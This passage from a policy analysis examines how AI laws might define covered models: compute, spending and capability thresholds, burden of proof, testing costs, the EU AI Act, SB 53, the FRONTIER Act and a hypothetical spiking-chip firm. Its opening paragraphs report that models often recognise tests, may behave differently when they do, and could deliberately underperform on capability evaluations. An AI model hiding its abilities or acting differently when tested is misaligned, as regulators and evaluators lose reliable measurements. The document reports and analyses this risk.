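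For a random pair of one test and one non-test transcript, the models rated the test transcript as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested did best. The newest models in the study include Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so today's best models may well do better.

A model that can spot a test when asked doesn't necessarily notice one unprompted, and Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound. There is also some evidence from inside the models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used the internal activity of each of six models to distinguish test prompts from real ones.

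Researchers disagree about whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which altering models' awareness of being tested changed their safety-related behaviour, though in different directions for different models. It cites another in which adding or removing written remarks about being tested had little or no effect on the answers.

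A model's ability to detect tests is less of a problem for a capability trigger than for tests of good behaviour. A model can behave better than usual when it detects a test, but detection doesn't help it solve a problem that is beyond it, unless it finds a way to cheat. However, it could deliberately underperform, and a low score alone would not rule that out.

A tester may decline to give a result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator refused to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. A statute would have to state whether a model without a valid result is covered or exempt.

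### A score of 149 and a threshold of 150

Suppose the law covers models with a capability score of 150 or more, and a new model scores 149, with a 90 per cent interval of 146 to 153. The regulator can tell that the model is close to the threshold and slightly more likely to be below it than above it, but not whether the law covers it. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, the chance that the true score is above 150 is between 34 and 41 per cent.

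More testing might not settle it. If all the error came from random variation between runs, shrinking the upper margin from 4 points to 1 would take about 16 times as many runs. But some of the error comes from the choice of benchmarks, and repeating the same ones doesn't reduce that part.

The law can settle the case by deciding who has to prove what.

| Rule | Result for this model | Score at which the result changes |
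|---|---|---|
| The regulator must show that the model is probably above 150 | Exempt | About 150 |
| The regulator must show this with 95 per cent confidence | Exempt | About 153 |
| The developer must show with 95 per cent confidence that the model is below 150 | Covered | About 146 |
| The law adds a safety margin of 4 points | Covered | 146 |

For models scoring between 146 and 153, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Placing it on the developer makes sense for light duties, such as publishing a safety report, because a mistake has minor consequences. The last two rules give nearly the same result, but the safety-margin rule is clearer because a developer can compare two numbers without arguing about statistics.

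The interval also leaves out weak elicitation, which biases scores downward. Near the middle of the scale, a gain of 12 percentage points corresponds to about 2 points of capability on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and about 6 on one with WeirdML's. If every test in the index gained that much from a bigger budget, the model's true score would be between 151 and 155. That assumption is generous, because scores on three of the five benchmarks above hardly changed, but the possible bias is still a reason to prefer a cautious margin.

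Anthropic had a dispute of this kind in 2026. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version of its report, Anthropic called a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR, which had access to that version, calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

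METR then made its own estimate that scores on Anthropic's capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, with inside access, and the range still included values above and below 2. On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

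### What the tests cost

Hugging Face reports that running nine models once on each of nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000, or about $4,400 per model. Running every test eight times to average out the noise would raise the total to $320,000, or about $36,000 per model. A single pass of PaperBench, in which a model has to replicate 20 research papers, costs about $9,500. The leaderboard team skipped one test of Claude Opus 4.1 because they expected it to cost $20,000.

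Generous elicitation raises these costs. Five million tokens is about 78 times the usual budget for Humanity's Last Exam, so a run that costs $100 at the usual budget could cost up to $7,800. Tests of dangerous abilities may also need specialists, whose time isn't included in these figures.

The $36,000 is less than 0.03 per cent of the $139 million that a frontier developer would pay for a training run of 10^26 operations at the rental price used earlier, but more than a third of what a start-up spent if its training cost $100,000.

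Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, gives the cost of testing as its main argument against relying on capability alone. Without some cheaper filter, such as training compute, every developer would have to run expensive tests on every new model, and most would learn that they were exempt. The article predicts that this would put many start-ups out of business and help the biggest companies. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), though critical of compute thresholds, also warns that regulators may be overwhelmed if too many models need close scrutiny.

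The objection is strong against a law that requires every model to take the full test, but a law could start with a short one. Researchers have cut the compute for one large set of question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping the ranking of models nearly the same. Others reduced a test of 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2 per cent. Models that did badly on the short test would be exempt, and only the rest would take the full one.

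Small models are also cheap to run. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark on natural hazards and other earth science, cost $3,272 to run on Claude Fable 5 and $43 on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Testing whether a model reaches a fixed level keeps getting cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year.

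Short tests work much less well for agents, which pose the hacking risk. Hugging Face estimates that they could cut the cost of testing agents by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, because each task is a long series of steps. One pass of a programming benchmark can cost over $2,200, and *EarlyEval* (2026) proposes to save money by predicting how a run will end before it finishes. A screening test would need at least a few agent tasks, because exam questions alone would miss a specialised hacking model. Those tasks would account for most of the test's cost.

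A government could also pay. If 1,000 developers a year took a $50 screening test and 50 of them then took the $36,000 version, the bill would be about $1.9 million. Even if agent tasks made the screening ten times as expensive, the total would be $2.3 million. The UK already pays for this kind of work through its AI Security Institute. Finding enough qualified testers would be harder than funding the tests.

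Private money is also available. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in independent evaluation over five years, but acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding it. An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to keep the developer happy. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, but accepted free use of the models. A fee on large developers, collected and spent by a public body, would avoid most of this conflict of interest.

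### Fair notice, looking away and appeals

People should be able to find out what a law requires before they break it. A secret or changing test makes that difficult. In an extreme example, Lewis points out that GPT-5's score on Epoch AI's index went from 2.7 to 150 only because Epoch AI changed the scale. A statute that set its threshold at "150 on the index" would have to name the version.

As with the NSA's benchmark, the regulator could keep the questions secret but publish its method and a practice set. It could also promise to test each model with the version in force when its training run started, and give the developer some weeks after a positive result before the duties begin.

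A capability trigger also gives developers a reason not to test their models. A company that never tests for hacking ability never learns that it has duties, and one that tests with a small budget may get a misleadingly low score. Making the screening test compulsory would address the first problem. To address the second, the law could set a minimum level of testing effort, require the developer to keep the logs, and treat a large model as covered until someone has tested it properly. It could also reduce the penalty for a late discovery if the developer reports it voluntarily.

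Developers will want to appeal, sometimes with good reason. On two of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's benchmarks, the test environment had problems in about 40 per cent of runs. A developer should be able to see the logs from its model's runs and ask a different tester to repeat the test with fresh questions. The appeal has to be quick. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June and Claude Fable 5.2 in November, so a year-long case would end after a newer model had been released. During the appeal, the developer could keep the model secure and postpone the other duties.

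### What a checker has to see

To confirm a capability score, a checker needs the model without its safeguards, a large token budget and the developer's own best tools, not just access to a public chatbot. The checker also needs to search the training data for leaked test questions and read the model's written reasoning to see whether it detected that it was being tested. Finally, the checker has to confirm that the tested model is the one the developer uses or releases.

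Until recently it was unclear whether companies would allow this. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) went further in October, announcing that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company, each within an agreed scope.

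Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand the removal of information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR can tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes these terms from Anthropic.

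METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. So a trusted insider can check a company's figures, but a competitor or a court would mostly have to trust the insider's conclusions. A law could give a court or a second evaluator the unredacted version in confidence.

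This arrangement is feasible for the five to ten frontier developers that Ball and Ramakrishnan count in the United States. The companies volunteered, though, and a statute would have to make the access compulsory. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A start-up with an unfamiliar machine would be hardest to check, because few outsiders would understand the machine and nobody would have run the standard tests on one like it.

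### Testing a machine that learns during the exam

Tests written for language models rely on the tester being able to start each attempt fresh. McFadyen and colleagues gave each model ten attempts at every task, and no attempt affected the next. A brain-like machine that keeps learning would remember the first attempt during the second. Its score would rise, and the tester couldn't tell how much of the rise came from ability and how much from practice on the same question. The test questions would also leak, because the machine would store them in its connections.

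The tester could restore an earlier copy of the machine before each attempt, as with a loss test. This should work for a digital spiking chip, but small physical differences between circuits could make an exact copy impossible on an analog chip, so the tester might need several machines or a fresh set of questions for each attempt. Turning off learning would also make the attempts comparable, but it might understate the danger, since an attacker would leave it on. A regulator could run the test both ways and use the higher score.

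Test budgets also need a different unit, because a machine that doesn't produce text has no tokens to count. The tester would have to limit time, energy or money instead. The methods for detecting test awareness are hard to apply to such a machine, because they rely on transcripts, written reasoning or the internal layout of language models.

Tests transfer best when anyone can check the result. In a hacking exercise, for example, anyone can check whether the machine took the hidden file. The AI Security Institute scores one simulated network attack by how many of 32 steps the attacker completes. Written expert questions transfer worst, since the machine may not be able to read them.

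## How can several tests be combined, and how would each rule treat a new kind of machine?

Every trigger discussed so far has a gap. An operation count misses machines without countable operations, a money threshold misses cheap training, and a capability test produces results late. Legislators often respond by using more than one test, and how they combine the tests determines which gaps remain.

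Rules can combine tests in four main ways. An "and" rule covers a model or developer that meets every test, while an "or" rule covers one that meets any of them. A staged rule uses an easy test to decide who must take a more demanding one. A presumption covers a model that meets a simple test unless its developer shows that it should be exempt. The EU uses a presumption and can also add other models individually.

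Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, of which 20 are dangerous. Test A covers 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Test B covers 80 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. If the tests make their mistakes independently, the results are:

| Rule | Dangerous models covered, out of 20 | Harmless models covered, out of 980 |
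|---|---|---|
| Test A alone | 18 | 49 |
| Test B alone | 16 | 98 |
| A and B | about 14 | about 5 |
| A or B | almost 20 | about 142 |

New hardware makes the tests more likely to miss the same models. A cheap spiking machine could lower the operation count, the training cost and the electricity bill together, so a model that falls below one of these thresholds would probably fall below the others. If test B missed every dangerous model that test A missed, the "or" rule would cover 18 dangerous models, the same as test A alone. An "or" rule therefore helps most when its tests fail for different reasons, as a cost test and a hacking test would.

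### "And" rules

SB 1047 required both an operation count and a training cost above set thresholds, and SB 53's heaviest duties require the same of operation count and revenue. Under either rule, a developer with no operation count is exempt, however high its training cost or revenue.

Extra conditions are politically attractive because each one exempts someone who might otherwise oppose the bill. To answer opponents of SB 53, legislators raised the bill's revenue threshold and exempted foundation models (broadly trained, general-purpose models) below its compute threshold, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

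A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, goes further. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts with the states' threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A developer above it is "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must then publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. A government-licensed organisation also assesses how well it controls catastrophic risk.

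These size tests take effect sooner than SB 53's because the bill applies them on the first day of each month. The start-up described earlier, which spends $2 billion before selling much, would count as large within about a month of passing $50 million in revenue. But a developer that has not trained a model above 10^26 operations isn't a frontier developer under the bill, whatever it earns or spends.

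Other federal proposals use money tests differently. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a June draft of the Great American AI Act would apply a revenue threshold even to ordinary "frontier developers", a group the state laws define by compute alone. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill following OpenAI* describes a bill with two money tests, which are more than $100 million worth of computing to develop the system and at least $500 million in yearly revenue from it. These tests avoid the need to count operations on a new machine, but a small company with cheap hardware would meet neither.

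### A rule that needs two measures out of six

Oldham (2026), in *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, proposed a more flexible rule as a California ballot initiative, number 25-0034. The amended text, dated 5 January 2026, defines a "Frontier AI Company" by three requirements. The company must do substantial frontier AI research in California, which means having either its main research site or at least 100 relevant staff there. It must control an AI system above a capability threshold. And it must meet at least two of these six measures of scale:

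| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Market valuation, if AI is a substantial part of the business | More than $10 billion |
| Capital raised for AI development | More than $1 billion |
| Yearly spending on AI research and development | More than $500 million |
| Yearly revenue from AI-enabled products or services | More than $500 million |
| Training compute | More than 10^26 floating-point operations, or an adjusted figure |
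| AI staff worldwide | More than 500 |

If a rule requires any two of six measures, 10 of the 15 possible pairs don't include compute, so a large company could switch to a machine with no operation count and still be covered. Requiring two measures instead of one also exempts companies that are unusual in only one way, such as a consultancy with 600 AI staff but little else on the list. But the five measures other than compute all describe a big company, so a small one could meet none of them.

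A new state commission would set the capability threshold. Until it did, a system could qualify in any of three ways: by using more than 10^26 operations, by passing professional exams in at least three of five fields (law, medicine, accounting, engineering and financial analysis), or by working on complex tasks for more than 48 hours without human help. Only the first depends on the training hardware. Good models in late 2026 could probably pass the exams easily, so the size measures would be the main limit on the law's coverage during this period.

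The initiative also exempts any system whose parameters its developer has released under a fully open licence, regardless of the system's size or ability. The developer must assess the risks before the release. A company with one powerful model could therefore fall outside the definition by releasing its parameters, even though the model would then be harder to control.

### A cheap filter before an expensive test

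*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives each kind of threshold a different role. Compute is the first filter, as in Heim and Koessler's proposal. A capability threshold is used to decide whether a company needs more safety measures before a risky step such as a release. A risk threshold, a limit on expected harm, helps to set the capability threshold.

Analysts need a risk model, which traces how an ability could lead to harm, to get from a level of acceptable harm to a capability threshold. Suppose a regulator decides that no AI model should raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than 1 percentage point. Analysts estimate that a model able to find only well-known software flaws would raise it by 0.2 points, and that one able to break into a well-defended network unaided would raise it by 3 points. The capability threshold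 belongs between those two abilities. Koessler and colleagues think such estimates are still too unreliable to determine the capability threshold alone, so they would treat the risk threshold as one consideration among several.

The UK nuclear industry has two risk thresholds. A yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. An AI law could also use two thresholds, exempting clearly weak models, covering clearly strong ones, and requiring a full test only for those in between.

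A filter saves money on testing, but a staged rule has the same gaps as an "and" rule, since a model must pass the filter before anyone tests it. If the filter is an operation count, a model trained on a machine that has no such count will never be tested, however good the capability test is. A legislature could make the filter an "or" rule with low thresholds, such as 10^25 operations or $10 million of computing. At the rental price used earlier, $10 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations on ordinary chips, so the money test would not cover much more than the EU's threshold does now. Harmless models that met either threshold would have to be tested, but they wouldn't have the full frontier obligations.

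### The EU's presumption and designation

In the EU Act, capability is the main test and compute is only evidence of it. The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two ways for a general-purpose model to fall into the systemic-risk category. Either the model has high-impact capabilities, which benchmarks can show and which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

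According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. Because the duty depends on the capability condition, it also applies to a model with no operation count. Without the presumption, though, the provider has to judge for itself whether its model is capable enough.

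The provider can seek an exemption in its notification, but it must show that the model's specific characteristics mean it "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. A developer whose inefficient machine used 3 × 10^25 operations to train a mediocre model might be able to show this. If the argument isn't well enough supported, the Commission must reject it, and the model stays in the category.

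The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It may do so when it learns of a risky model whose provider has not notified it. CSIS lists this power to reach smaller models as one difference in scope between the EU rules and the American bills. The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes designation as a complement to the threshold, based on an overall assessment of several criteria.

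Annex XIII of the Act (copied in Prighter's *Annex XIII*) lists those criteria, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the amount of computation. The Commission can count the computation in floating-point operations or treat it as "indicated by a combination of other variables", such as the estimated cost, time or energy of training. The annex also lists the kinds of input and output a model handles, its level of autonomy, and its numbers of business and end users.

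The criteria suit new hardware unusually well because they allow the use of cost, time or energy, but this flexibility applies only to designation. The presumption in Article 51 is still based only on floating-point operations. If a provider used the equivalent of 10^25 operations on an optical computer, it would therefore have nothing to disprove, and the Commission would have to make the case for designation. The law would still cover a capable model built on a new kind of machine, but the burden of proof would move from the company to the regulator.

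After the Commission designates a model, the provider must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give detailed new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The provider might have a good reason after six months, because a model that matched the best in March could be well behind by September. The Commission must also publish and update a list of the models in the category, while protecting trade secrets.

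Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, managed a group of 15 outside experts who produced six studies. One covers the compute threshold, and others cover how to identify high-impact capabilities, use safety benchmarks and account for a model's reach. The studies express the experts' views, not the Commission's.

In the compute study, Erben and colleagues suggest that providers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training, which would give the regulator notice before the model exists. This works well when a company reserves thousands of H100s for a planned number of operations. For a first training run on a spiking machine, the company would know what resources it was committing but not what compute total to report.

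### Who can change the numbers

Any design a legislature chooses will need to be revised. Erben and colleagues admit that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the expert report that followed the SB 1047 veto. They want lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as change the number.

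| Law or proposal | Who decides | What they can change | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, by delegated act | The threshold, benchmarks, indicators and designation criteria | Whenever necessary to reflect the state of the art |
| SB 53 as passed | The California Legislature, after recommendations from the Department of Technology | Anything, including the metric | Yearly recommendations, then a new law |
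| SB 53, earlier version | The Attorney General, by regulation | The definition of a covered developer | Legislators removed this power |
| FRONTIER Act | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, by regulation | The compute, revenue and spending figures, upwards only | A review at least every two years, and at least 180 days' notice of any change |
| Initiative 25-0034 | A new seven-member state commission | The capability threshold and how to measure it, and the compute figure | At least yearly, or immediately in an emergency |

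The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it, which conflicts with the act's own criteria. The Under Secretary must set thresholds that include the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking account of progress in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms could call for a lower threshold, because at the eight-month halving rate used earlier, a model that needed 10^26 operations when the act passed would need about 1.3 × 10^25 two years later. If the Under Secretary found at the first review that the threshold now missed dangerous models, Congress would have to pass another law to lower it.

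Legislators narrowed SB 53 in part by removing the Attorney General's power, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Yearly recommendations replaced that power, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* page lists no end date for them.

Suppose a company announces a powerful new machine in March 2027. California's next report would be due by 1 January 2028. If the legislature passed a bill in 2028, it might take effect in January 2029, almost two years after the announcement. The EU could act sooner by designating the first model trained on the machine, without changing any threshold. It could change the 10^25 figure later if more such models followed.

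The ballot initiative would move fastest. Its commission would have to review the capability threshold within 90 days if it was missing systems that posed a material risk. Emergency revisions would take effect on publication and expire after 180 days unless the commission confirmed them through its normal process. This would give developers less certainty, but newly covered companies would have 90 days to comply and could challenge a definition that didn't give fair notice. The Legislative Analyst's Office expects the commission to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees and penalties on AI companies (*A.G. File No. 2025-034*, 2026).

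### A frontier model for $15 million

An invented case shows how differently these rules would treat the same machine. A Californian firm trained its first large model, a language model as capable as the best released models, on spiking chips. There is no agreed way to count the chips' operations. The firm spent $60 million on AI research last year, including $15 million paid to a chipmaker for time on the chips. It had revenue of $50 million that year, its first year of sales. It has 120 staff, a valuation of $1 billion and $150 million raised from investors.

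"When" in the table means the earliest point at which the rule would identify the firm or its model. The last column assumes that the firm has a competent lawyer and honest engineers.

| Rule | Does it cover the firm? | When? | Who could check? | How sure could the firm be beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption, 10^25 FLOP | No, read literally | Never | Nobody, without an agreed count | Fairly sure it is outside the presumption |
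| State laws, 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Only if the law counts enough of the spikes' additions | At the planning stage | An inspector with the design and training records | Unsure until the state decides how to count |
| Count of every connection in the design | Possibly, depending on the network's size | At the planning stage | The same inspector | Fairly sure |
| H100-hours from an official benchmark | Depends on the benchmark task | Once someone has tested the machine | The regulator | Unsure |
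| SB 1047, operations and $100 million of computing | No | Never | An accountant, for the cost | Very sure it is exempt |
| $500 million in revenue | No | Never at its current size | An accountant | Very sure it is exempt |
| $100 million or $1 billion in yearly AI research | No | Never at its current size | An accountant, with help from an engineer | Fairly sure it is exempt |
| Pretraining loss, or effective compute read from an official curve | Probably | Late in training | An inspector with the model from before reinforcement learning | Moderately sure, from smaller runs |
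| Effective compute with one national multiplier | No, if the official count is zero | Never | Nobody, without an agreed count | Fairly sure it is exempt |
| Capability score | Yes | At a checkpoint or after training | An evaluator with full access | Unsure before training, fairly sure afterwards |
| Federal classified benchmark | Only if the model is good enough at hacking, and the duties are voluntary | When the firm asks, or after a government test | The NSA | Unsure |
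| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer | No | Never at its current size | An accountant, for the size tests | Very sure it isn't "large" |
| Kill switch bill | No | Never at its current size | An accountant | Very sure it is exempt |
| Initiative 25-0034 | No, because it meets at most one of the six measures | After it grows | The proposed commission | Fairly sure it is exempt for now |
| 10^26 filter, then a capability test | Only if the count passes the filter | At the planning stage, if at all | An inspector, then an evaluator | Unsure |
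| 10^25 operations or $10 million filter, then a capability test | Yes | Filter at the planning stage, full duties after the test | An accountant, then an evaluator | Very sure about the filter, less sure about the test |
| EU capability standard with designation | Yes under the standard, and the Commission can also designate it | When the firm knows its model will qualify, or when the Commission finds out | The Commission and its scientific panel | Unsure without a fixed benchmark |

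The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act's threshold as 10^26 "operations", while the bill itself specifies "integer or floating-point operations". Both versions could cover a digital spiking chip, but the firm might count one operation per spike and an inspector one per connection reached. Even under the inspector's count, the firm would be too small to face the heavier duties in either SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. Any other sales in the 36-month period would be enough for it to meet the federal bill's $50 million revenue test, but it would still be hundreds of millions of dollars short of the spending test.

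In the EU, a firm whose tests show that its model matches the best available has two weeks to notify the Commission. If the firm doesn't, the Commission has to learn about the model in some other way and gather enough evidence to designate it.

The Annex XIII substitutes for FLOP could lead to different conclusions about the same training run. Suppose a run cost $15 million and used only 500 megawatt-hours of electricity. On ordinary chips, $15 million would buy about 1.1 × 10^25 operations at the rental price used earlier, or 2.1 × 10^25 at Heim and Koessler's price, both above the EU threshold. But H100s, which draw about 700 watts each, would perform only about 10^24 operations with that much electricity, a tenth of the threshold. The run's length would be of little use unless the Commission also knew how many chips were running. Because the annex calls for an overall judgement, the Commission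 could rely on the cost or on test results, while the firm would cite its low electricity use.

The $10 million filter covers the firm before training starts, but the margin is small. If the chips were five times cheaper to use, the run would cost $3 million and fall below the threshold. A capability rule without a filter would still cover the model, if somebody tested it.

Coverage could also change quickly once the firm showed what it had built. If investors put in another $900 million at a valuation of $12 billion, the firm would have raised $1.05 billion in total, and that single deal would take it past the thresholds for two of the initiative's six measures. Under a $500 million revenue test, the firm might not be covered for years. Valuation is the only measure on the list that can rise just because people expect a model to be valuable, although a firm that avoided outside investors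 would have no obvious market price.

If a company the size of Google had trained the same model on the same chips, the tests based on research spending would cover the company immediately. Under SB 53, it would be in a similar position to Anthropic with its models below the threshold. An earlier model above 10^26 operations would make the company a large frontier developer, but it could release the new model without the usual report unless the state counted enough of the spikes' additions to put that model over the threshold.

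The case is hardest when a small firm never releases its model and uses it only for its own research. Users and outside testers would have nothing to examine, and the firm would have little revenue to report. The EU's capability standard would still apply if the law covered internal use, but the Commission would depend on the firm's honesty, an employee's warning or the chipmaker's records. A $10 million spending filter would require the firm to come forward before training, and an inspector could check the chipmaker's invoice.
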